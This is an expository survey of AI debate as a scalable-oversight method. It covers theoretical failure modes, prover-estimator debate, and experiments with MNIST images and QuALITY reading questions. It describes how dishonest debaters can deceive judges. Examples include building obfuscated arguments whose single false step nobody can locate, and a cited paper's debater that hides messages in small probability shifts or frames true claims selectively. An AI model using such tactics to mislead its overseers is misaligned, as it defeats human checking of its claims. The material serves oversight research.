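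The politician can find out which side has more examples by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The side with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. More generally, the politician can put all possible submissions in a random order and let the higher-ranked one win. Suppose one economist has 8 examples and the other has 32. If each submits their highest-ranked example, the economist with 8 wins 20 per cent of the time. If they submit sets of four instead, that economist has 70 possible sets against 35,960 and wins only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

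The better-supported side wins here because it has more arguments to choose from, and nobody has to expose a flaw. But the politician has to commit to the rule beforehand, and a good rule can be hard to design. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The approach also assumes that the right side has many more checkable arguments, which may not be true of a new programme that only 12 schools have tried.

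The better-supported side can be expected to win only if the judge can check what the debaters say. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) considers debaters who want only to persuade and can say anything. It proves that, in the worst case, the judge is wrong exactly as often as with no debate. The judge can always match that error rate by ignoring the debate, but may not be able to improve on it, because both sides can be equally persuasive whatever the truth is. Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium.

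### How many rounds the truth needs

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study the fourth premise in a simplified model. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. In each round, each debater reveals one feature. They can't usefully lie, because the judge could check, but they can choose what to show. After $N$ rounds, the judge makes the best estimate from the revealed features, ignoring the fact that the debaters chose them strategically. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate does better.

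The true answer wins if it depends on at most $N$ features, because either debater alone can reveal all of them. With $N+1$ features, the error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which debate fails.

Some questions are unfair to the honest debater. Suppose a plan is safe only if ten conditions all hold, and each debater has nine turns. The honest debater can confirm nine conditions, while the other debater can talk about something else and leave the tenth unconfirmed. A judge who thinks the tenth is unlikely to hold will reject the true claim that the plan is safe.

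Other questions stay unsettled until the judge has checked the last line. Suppose the answer depends on whether a calculation contains an odd or even number of sign errors, since two cancel out. A judge who has checked every line but one may know no more about the answer than at the start. If such errors are rare, the judge switches sides after finding each one and feels confident in the new answer, because they don't expect to find another.

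Finally, a debater can waste time. In the tutoring case, the critic might say that the exam board changed its marking scheme that spring. The proposer then has to spend a turn explaining that the change affected only older pupils, and the critic can keep raising such points until the debate ends.

Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater win by showing that the question can't be settled in the time allowed. This would help with the first two kinds of question, but if it is too easy to show, debaters will always argue that the question can't be settled instead of answering it.

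Short debates do much better when each argument is independent evidence, like the answers of unrelated people to a survey. The judge can then add up the weight of each side's arguments, and both sides do best by using their strongest first. Suppose one side is behind by 1 unit of evidence with three turns left, and its last argument was worth 0.2. Its remaining arguments can add at most 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total, so the judge can stop the debate. The verdict can still be wrong if one side had many more small arguments that it never had time to make.

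Kovařík and Carey also treat it as a warning sign when the judge's conclusion depends on which side speaks last. If the judge ends at 40 per cent in one order and 80 per cent in the other, the debate's answer can be at least 20 points from the truth. But a judge who ends at the same figure in both orders may still be wrong, as in the sign-error case, where the judge might end at 50 per cent either way.

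### The image experiments

Irving and colleagues tried their idea on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and could choose misleading pixels but not fake ones.

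The judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when given six random pixels, and sided with the honest debater 88.9 per cent of the time when given six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours debate because the judge in a debate chose between two digits instead of ten, although Irving and colleagues let the liar try all nine wrong digits and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them worked.

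In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Making the liar commit to a wrong digit helped the honest debater a good deal, just as the proposer in the sum was held to 412.

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it couldn't show whether the opponent mattered. A follow-up in 2026 added consultancy, in which a single agent chose all the evidence. The judge saw four of an image's 36 squares. The first agent committed to whichever answer it expected to score best with the judge, and the main measure was how often that answer was right. The last column below shows the result if that agent expected the judge to see four random squares.

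| Images | Consultancy | Debate | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Digits, with simple statistical cues removed | 72.0% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Small colour photographs | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy but was no better overall than randomly chosen squares. The consultant had searched for the rare squares that fooled the judge, and the opponent made this harder. That benefit doesn't come from narrowing a dispute to a step the judge can check.

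The judge in those runs had learned only from random squares. When the experimenters trained judges on the evidence each protocol produced and showed them the first agent's answer, debate's advantage disappeared. On the digits, consultancy scored 94.4 per cent, compared with 93.3 to 94.1 per cent for two-turn debates and about 88 to 89 per cent for four-turn debates. The judges had learned mostly to believe the first agent, which usually told the truth because the judges could catch enough of its lies. Hiding which agent revealed which square made little difference.

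These results count against the idea that adding an opponent always helps, but they are weak evidence about debates in words. The judges could follow an argument but lacked evidence, and four squares of an image give debaters little to argue about.

### Debaters who believe what they argue

In most experiments, a "lie" is just a wrong answer that the experimenter told a model to defend. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues object that lying also requires the speaker to think the claim is false. A model that believes a wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one.

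In one experiment, researchers asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and kept the 145 on which each model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated these before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they held. This fits the idea that lying is harder, but the judge may have shared their views. It chose the same side of a given dilemma in about 85 per cent of its verdicts, whoever was arguing. If the debaters and the judge shared most of their opinions, a debater who argued sincerely was usually also defending the judge's view.

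However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which view their author held, it rated those that went against the author's own view as clearer and more relevant than those that matched it. Carro and colleagues also found that, when debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. Kovařík and Carey treat this kind of order effect as a warning.

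The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the correct side wins. In any case, the argument from flaws doesn't depend on whether the proposer is sincere, because a proposer who believes that the total is 412 still has to include the extra 10 hours somewhere in the argument.

### What a win would establish

If all five premises hold, a debater with a true claim can win by arguing honestly, and one with a false claim will lose to a good opponent. Some of what the winner said may still be unsound.

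Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, and 60 really do. The claim is true, but six of Alice's reasons are false, and a critic who checks one of the 66 at random will find a false one only 9 per cent of the time. In the tutoring debate, the proposer said that scores at the 12 schools had been flat for three years. The critic responded without disputing this statement, so the official never checked it. If the proposer had then won by producing good figures for the other schools, the statement would still have been unchecked.

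A true claim can also lose. A proposer who gives the correct total of 402 hours, but splits it into 186 and 216, has made two mistakes that cancel out. The critic can dispute either half and win. The official should conclude only that the proposer's working was wrong, since the total may still be correct.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to penalize any statement that the opponent shows to be misleading, even if the statement doesn't settle the question. That would give debaters a reason to keep their minor points accurate, though only if opponents attack them.

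Even if the better-supported side wins, a debater can still choose among true statements for reasons of its own. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater that reports a series of probabilities to a judge who tolerates small errors. The debater can shift each report slightly, without losing, to convey information about an unrelated matter, and over many rounds these shifts can add up to a lot of information. The paper adds that a debater can also choose which correct claims to present and how to order and frame them. For example, a debater defending a claim about tutoring could take all its examples from schools that use one company's software. Every example might be accurate and the verdict correct, but an official following the debate would come away with a good opinion of the company that nobody had argued for or tested.

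## Arguments too long or tangled for anyone to find the flaw

When the proposer gave a false total for the hours of tutoring, the critic could add up the records and see which half contained the mistake. But a critic may know that a claim is false without being able to find the flaw in the argument for it. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem while staging debates between people. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain that their work in the second half of 2019 looked for ways to get correct answers from experts when non-experts evaluate the answers. Barnes and Christiano reported the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, without a solution.

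### Debates about physics

The debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, often paid little attention or reasoned badly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves.

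Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters were evasive, so the new rules required both sides to state explicit claims and continue the debate on one disputed claim. Others used a vague term and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, which let the opponent question a copy of the debater from when it made the statement, with no knowledge of the later debate. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.

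A debater could also make only true statements that together gave a false impression. Barnes and Christiano let the opponent respond by moving the debate to whether the statements favoured the answer, which is close to asking whether the reasons support the claim. None of these rules helped when the opponent didn't know which statement to attack.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

An obfuscated argument reaches a wrong conclusion because a few of its steps are false. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say which steps are false. The argument also has so many steps that checking a few is unlikely to turn up a false one.

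A critic can name a missing premise, but an obfuscated argument may leave nothing out, and its reasons may fully support the claim if they are all true. The critic has to guess which part is wrong. Length alone doesn't make an error hard to find. A critic needs only 20 stages to expose a false total for a million schools, because the critic knows at each stage which half is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement, F. The debater picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true, and argues:

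> A is true.
> If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose a debater defends a false claim with two lines, "A" and "If A, then the claim is true." In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, only the second line is false, and if A is false, only the first line is. Nobody can tell which line is false without finding out whether A is true. The debater can then defend each line in much the same way, using another uncertain statement, which gives four lines with exactly one false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 lines, and still only one is false.

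The debater built the physics arguments with a looser version of this method. They picked a subclaim that was probably true if the answer was right and about 50 per cent likely if it was wrong, then argued that the subclaim was true and that it implied the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

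Suppose an argument has 1,000 plausible steps and one of them is false. An honest opponent who can only guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the false step. The opponent can truthfully claim only that any given step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct. The proposer says 100 per cent, the judge checks the step, and it nearly always turns out to be correct. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the false one.

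Surviving such a debate gives the judge almost no evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose half of all such arguments are sound, and the critic refutes none of those and only one in 1,000 of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 arguments, 500 sound ones and an average of 499.5 unsound ones would survive. A surviving argument would then have a 50.03 per cent chance of being sound, compared with 50 per cent before the debate.

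The judge also cannot simply reject arguments that are too long or tangled to check, because a dishonest opponent can claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere. In two of the honest physics arguments, the debaters had written about 30 steps and were less than halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

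### Looking for signs of obfuscation

Some obfuscated arguments may be easy to recognise. RSA-2048 is a very large number. A quick test shows that it is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater who says it has none can split the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither contains one. The opponent knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

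Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof behind the quick test would be much easier to find than a factor. The dishonest debater's failure to find such a mistake would then be some evidence that the proof is correct.

They saw no similar solution for the physics arguments. Honest experts often reach answers by intuition and then have to construct explicit steps for a layperson, so a mismatch between an argument and how the debater reached the answer isn't a reliable sign of dishonesty. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge can't rely on those features either.

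The evidence for this is fairly thin. It is mostly a few arguments the researchers built themselves, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They were also less sure that obfuscation mattered in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has plenty of other tricks. Still, the logical recipe shows that careless opponents aren't the only cause of the problem.

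Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish trust in arguments small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, and in arguments robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. They also thought that many important decisions rest on neither kind.

### Writing out every step

One reply is to make the whole argument short enough for the opponent to check. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice writes out every step behind her answer in a form that a person could judge. As in the circuit example, the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes.

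Bob can check every step himself, so he can't lose track of the argument. If the argument has $T$ steps, an honest debater needs work roughly proportional to $T \log T$. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is.

Human judgements vary, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because of a clear flaw in its methods. She estimates that 75 per cent of people would agree that the study has this flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent.

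This version requires that small errors in the individual judgements don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a procedure $K$-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every judgement by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$. With $K=5$, changing the probability of every judgement by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than five percentage points.

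The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$. Even with $K=1$, the constants in the proof mean that the judge must collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step to detect errors as small as 1 in 600. (A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.) In the worst case, $K$ can be as large as the number of steps, and the judge would do better to check every step.

A more basic limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem quickly, while the version that people can judge is too long to produce. If a model takes 1,000 steps, and each needs another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps.

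Alice could write down her 1,000 steps and explain only the one Bob picks, which would take 2,000 steps in total instead of a million. But Bob then has to know which step to pick, and if neither debater can tell, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

The same post considers letting Bob test whether Alice could have known what she claims. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes he has chosen and challenge Alice to factor the product. If she can't, her assurance that a range contains no factors is very weak evidence. This works only when Bob can create similar problems whose answers he already knows, and the post includes examples where the approach fails.

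### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach, which some of them first published in 2025. Bob no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
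2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat the process.
5. At the last level, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

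Let $p$ be Bob's estimate for the current claim, and let $a$ be 1 if Alice says it is too low, $-1$ if she says it is too high, and 0 otherwise. The protocol draws true-or-false answers at random from Bob's new probabilities for the subclaims, and sets $v$ to 1 if those answers make the claim true and to 0 if they don't. With $k$ levels still to go, Alice receives

$$r^k a\,(v-p)$$

and Bob loses the same amount. At the last level, $v$ is the judge's answer. The number $r$ is less than 1, so the stakes rise as the debate goes deeper. If Bob gave the claim 0.9 and his probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.6, Alice gains $0.3r^k$ on average by having said "too high". In a debate with $d$ levels of splitting, she also gets a small opening reward, $r^{d+1}$, if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

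Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims. The claim depends on all ten, one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim at random, says that 90 per cent is too low and sends it to the judge, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing, so she no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from herself as well as from Bob.

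But a dishonest Bob can say the same when all ten subclaims are true. With 1,000 subclaims, he could reject the claim while being wrong by only 0.001 about each, so Alice would win very little by exposing him. The protocol therefore protects a true claim only if its argument is stable.

### What stability requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

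$$\Pr(\text{the claim's answer comes out wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

however the errors in the subclaims are related. A low $\rho$ means a robust argument. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims, a 10 per cent chance of error in each can make the claim certain to come out wrong, so $\rho$ is 10. With 1,000 necessary steps, it is 1,000.

In the example where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, about a quarter of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so $\rho$ is only about 4. The 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error.

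The protocol sets $r$ to $1/\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and every split is stable, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average by being honest, whatever Bob does. If Bob underestimates her claim, he eventually has to contradict either himself or the judge, and stability stops him from spreading the contradiction so thinly that his penalty is small.

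They also prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{c}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $c$ is the proportion of questions she answers correctly and $\eta$ is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. If Alice lies on 20 per cent of questions, she can therefore earn at most 80 per cent of the honest payoff, plus $\eta$. This holds even if her arguments are unstable. A true claim with only an unstable argument can still lose.

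The guarantee against lying holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a particular lie. Because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. Their proof constructs Bob by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the truth, which nobody could do in practice. It therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him.

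The amount of computation in the proof also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice can't put 99 studies in front of Bob at once.

### Checking the parts that matter most

In the 2026 protocol from Li and colleagues, Bob checks one of Alice's statements at random. This protocol is simpler and covers the same class of stable arguments. If some parts of an argument matter more than others, Bob is more likely to check the parts where fewer errors could overturn the claim.

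Suppose Alice recommends tutoring because the district can hire enough tutors and because most of nine trials found that tutoring works. She says that seven trials did. The recommendation fails if the district can't hire the tutors, or if at least three of the seven trials didn't find what she says. Bob gives each part a weight, so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. Hiring gets a weight of 1 and each of the seven trials gets $1/3$, for a sum of

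$$1 + 7 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{10}{3}.$$

This minimum sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals $\rho$. Bob then picks each part with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum, so he checks hiring 30 per cent of the time and each trial 10 per cent. If Alice's claim is false, Bob has at least a 30 per cent chance of checking one of her false statements, whether she lied about hiring or about three of the trials.

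If each split has a sensitivity of at most $\rho$, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ after $d$ levels. This guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate. Bob also doesn't need to adapt to Alice's strategy, which should make training easier.

Bob can still need many debates. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, he needs about 3,070 for a 95 per cent chance of catching a false claim, far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims in a full argument with 99 subclaims at each split. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it uses people's judgements but no knowledge of how they reach them. In this example, any such method that is right at least 95 per cent of the time needs at least 922 judgements. For an argument made of 1,000 steps that all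 have to be true, Bob can do no better than search through the steps.

If the argument is stable, though, an opponent may not be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They give protocols in which a single model proves its answer to a judge who spot-checks the human judgements behind it. If the answer would survive errors in up to 1 per cent of the judgements, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks, ignoring constant factors. Their method requires a precise description of the whole procedure in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice break down her claim as the debate proceeds. Even so, it weakens the case for using debate on stable arguments, where debate has its best guarantees.

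### A test with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Each question was about a passage of several thousand words, and the models debated a claim that one of the suggested answers was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims, and the estimator gave each one a probability. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

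Guan and Hou first used a model with 1 billion parameters in each role and trained for up to 100 rounds. They updated the estimator every round to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover every five rounds to increase its reward. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent. The prover hardly changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

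In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50 per cent. The theorem for true claims assumes a prover that can split claims sensibly and answer every part, so it doesn't apply to a prover like this one.

Guan and Hou say their result doesn't refute the theory. They attribute it to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn, not only to the models' small size. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the models were both small and bad at the task. They also trained the estimator only for accuracy instead of using the protocol's payoffs, kept the debates short, and didn't measure obfuscation. The result is a good reason to doubt that training will find the honest strategy just because one exists in theory. It provides very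 little evidence about whether a capable prover could still win with an obfuscated argument.

### Which real arguments are stable?

Arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence are the most promising. A review of 100 studies may still be right if ten of them contain mistakes, and a legal case may still be sound if it loses one witness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer whose code passes many tests. No single test shows that the code works, but together the tests can make a good case that it does, even if a few of them are poor.

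Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one false lemma can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. That won't help with a legal contract, which no software can fully check and in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. It also won't help with a plan in which every stage has to succeed, or with a claim that a computer system has no security holes.

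Many arguments are stable at the top level but unstable at lower levels. For example, if two-thirds of the studies on tutoring support it, $\rho$ is about 4 for the review as a whole. But if each study's result depends on ten things having gone right, $\rho$ is 10 at the next level, and Bob's guaranteed chance of reaching a false statement falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 40. The physics arguments were probably unstable throughout, and an honest debater who used them under these rules would lose. The debater would have a stronger case with several independent ways of reaching the same answer, if they could find them.

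Stability also doesn't protect against a mistake that the judge makes every time. If all the studies used a test that favours tutored pupils and the judge doesn't recognise the problem, Alice will win whichever study Bob sends to the judge.

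## When the judge cannot see the evidence

To test debate, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer alone but the experimenter can. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, as did several later studies. The debaters have read the story, but the judge has had little or no time to read it. This information gap stands in for the gap between a person and a model that knows far more.

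The questions come from the QuALITY dataset. On the hardest ones, most readers given only 45 seconds with the story chose a wrong answer, while all readers with unlimited time chose the right one. The debaters argue over the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Since the stories are obscure fiction, general knowledge hardly helps. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, the judge's initial confidence was within five percentage points of 50-50 in 91 per cent of debates.

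A dishonest debater could make up a different plot, so debaters can show the judge exact quotations from the story, which software checks. The program that Khan and colleagues used marks a quotation as verified if the same words appear in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitals. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. In Michael and colleagues' debates, quotations could reveal at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story per round.

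A story has no facts beyond its text, so the right answer is normally the one that the whole text best supports, which is less often true outside fiction. But the judge sees only the lines the debaters chose, and those may support the wrong answer.

### Two studies that found no benefit

In the first study, 14 experienced writers each wrote short arguments for one of the two answers and attached one to three passages from the story. The 194 judges, recruited online, then had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They could always see the story, and sometimes they also saw the selected passages, either alone or with the arguments.

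Both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting on about half of the questions. On these questions, adding the passages raised judges' accuracy from 68.0 per cent with the story alone to 73.3 per cent, but adding the arguments as well didn't help (71.7 per cent). Judges were also more likely to choose an answer if it came with a longer argument or more passages. When they saw the arguments too, each extra passage made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it came with.

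Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither writer had answered the other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a counter-argument from each side. Its 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent after reading both rounds of argument, compared with 74.8 per cent and 17.5 per cent when they saw only the passages. The differences were not statistically significant. When the scoring favoured abstaining below 75 per cent confidence, judges were wrong about 13 per cent of the time with or without arguments.

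### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Nineteen people, mostly members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters after each round and decided when to end the debate. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates, compared with 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, in which the debater has no opponent. The best possible score was probably about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

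A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time if the protocols were equally good, so the evidence is not very strong. The comparison also wasn't fully randomised, because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy only partway through. The difference remained just significant after they adjusted for who was judging.

Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the story. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5 per cent of the text, while consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8 per cent. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a judge who answers "50-50" without reading anything scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better on average by always answering "50-50".

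Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts, about 25 under each protocol. In 52 per cent of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 46 per cent of the debate errors, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence. Judges missed clear arguments in 38 per cent of the debate errors, and in 33 per cent they stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds. An error could have several causes, and with so few errors, each one accounts for about four percentage points.

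This suggests that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, because the side with the right answer will miss less evidence. Consultancy should get worse, because a skilled consultant will hide evidence better. But the debater with the wrong answer will improve too, and Michael and colleagues concede that their debaters may not have found the best dishonest strategies.

They also tried GPT-4 as the debater, still with human judges, and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also so bad at deceiving judges that they did better when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it defended the right one (74 per cent). With only 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the result is compatible with anything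 from a 15-point disadvantage for debate to a 10-point advantage.

### More persuasive models

Khan and colleagues improved the debates by having models write several versions of each argument and choosing among them. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round a debater could write up to 150 words and a consultant up to 300. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The table shows how often human and model judges were right.

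| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Some judges needed more certainty than others. People were at least 75 per cent confident in their verdicts in 65 per cent of the debates without judge questions, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. Michael and colleagues' judges were right in only 88 per cent of debates even when they were at least 95 per cent sure.

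Khan and colleagues next tested whether more persuasive debaters help or mislead the judge. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, using four models and different ways of selecting or revising arguments, and gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

The main experiment's debater had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5, with the same selection from 16 arguments, had a rating of −60, so the main experiment's debater should beat GPT-3.5 about 76 per cent of the time. Calculating these ratings requires only the judge's verdicts, not the right answers.

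Judges reached more accurate verdicts when higher-rated debaters argued against copies of themselves, but less accurate verdicts when consultants were more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, and helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong answers.

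The debaters may also have been bad at lying. Models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which makes a judge look better than it is. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by using tempting wrong answers. Picking the best of 16 arguments also puts much less pressure on a model than training it to win.

### What changed between the studies

The judges in Parrish and colleagues' study also had quotations, so adding quotations doesn't explain the positive results. Their study differed in that the comparison group also saw the quoted passages for both answers. It therefore tested whether arguments add anything to quotations.

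In a similar test by Khan and colleagues, a model judge was most accurate when debaters could give only quotations, less accurate when they could give both quotations and arguments, and least accurate when they could give only arguments. Their arguments mostly helped the side with the wrong answer. Nobody repeated this test with people, but 81 per cent of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

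Michael and colleagues credit their success partly to longer debates and to judges' questions. But Khan and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, which suggests that questions aren't essential. The model judge did best after one or two rounds. Replies may still matter to human judges, who had three rounds in every debate.

The debaters' skill probably matters more. Khan and colleagues' human judges did worse when weaker models debated. But poor writing is unlikely to explain the earlier null results. In Parrish and colleagues' second study, raters gave a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments an average score of more than 7 out of 10.

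The most important changes were probably the judge's access to the story and the choice of baseline. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves, so they needed the debaters less. In the later studies, judges had to rely on the debaters and were compared with judges who heard only one side. No experiment changed these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. But the results don't contradict each other, because hearing two sides can be better than hearing one even if the arguments add nothing to the quotations.

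### Is forced consultancy a fair comparison?

The even split between right and wrong answers makes consultancy easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede, and this matters for the ten-point gap that Michael and colleagues found. Their judges were right about 60 per cent of the time when the human consultant defended the wrong answer, which implies about 88 per cent when the consultant defended the right one. If a consultant is right with probability $h$, and judges go on behaving in the same way, their accuracy is

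$$0.60(1-h) + 0.88h.$$

This reaches debate's 84 per cent when $h$ is about 0.86. With a consultant who is right nine times in ten, judges would score about 85 per cent, and a judge who always agreed with the consultant would score 90 per cent.

Michael and colleagues reply that consultancy is meant to represent the worst case of ordinary training, and that the even split lets the judge start from the same position as in a debate.

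I think this is a good reply if the aim is to catch a model's errors. Every debate includes a wrong answer, and judges rejected it 84 per cent of the time, whereas they caught a wrong consultant only 60 per cent of the time. But the reply doesn't show that the ten-point gap is what a user would gain by replacing an ordinary assistant with a debate. Open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer, is a better baseline for that. Fabien Roger's 2024 post *Open consultancy*, which Elasky and colleagues cite, discusses this.

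A debate shows the judge a case for each answer, while a consultancy shows a case for only one, and changing how often the consultant is wrong doesn't remove this difference. Judges might therefore do better with debate because they see both cases, not because the debaters respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates these explanations with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two independent consultancies, one for each answer.

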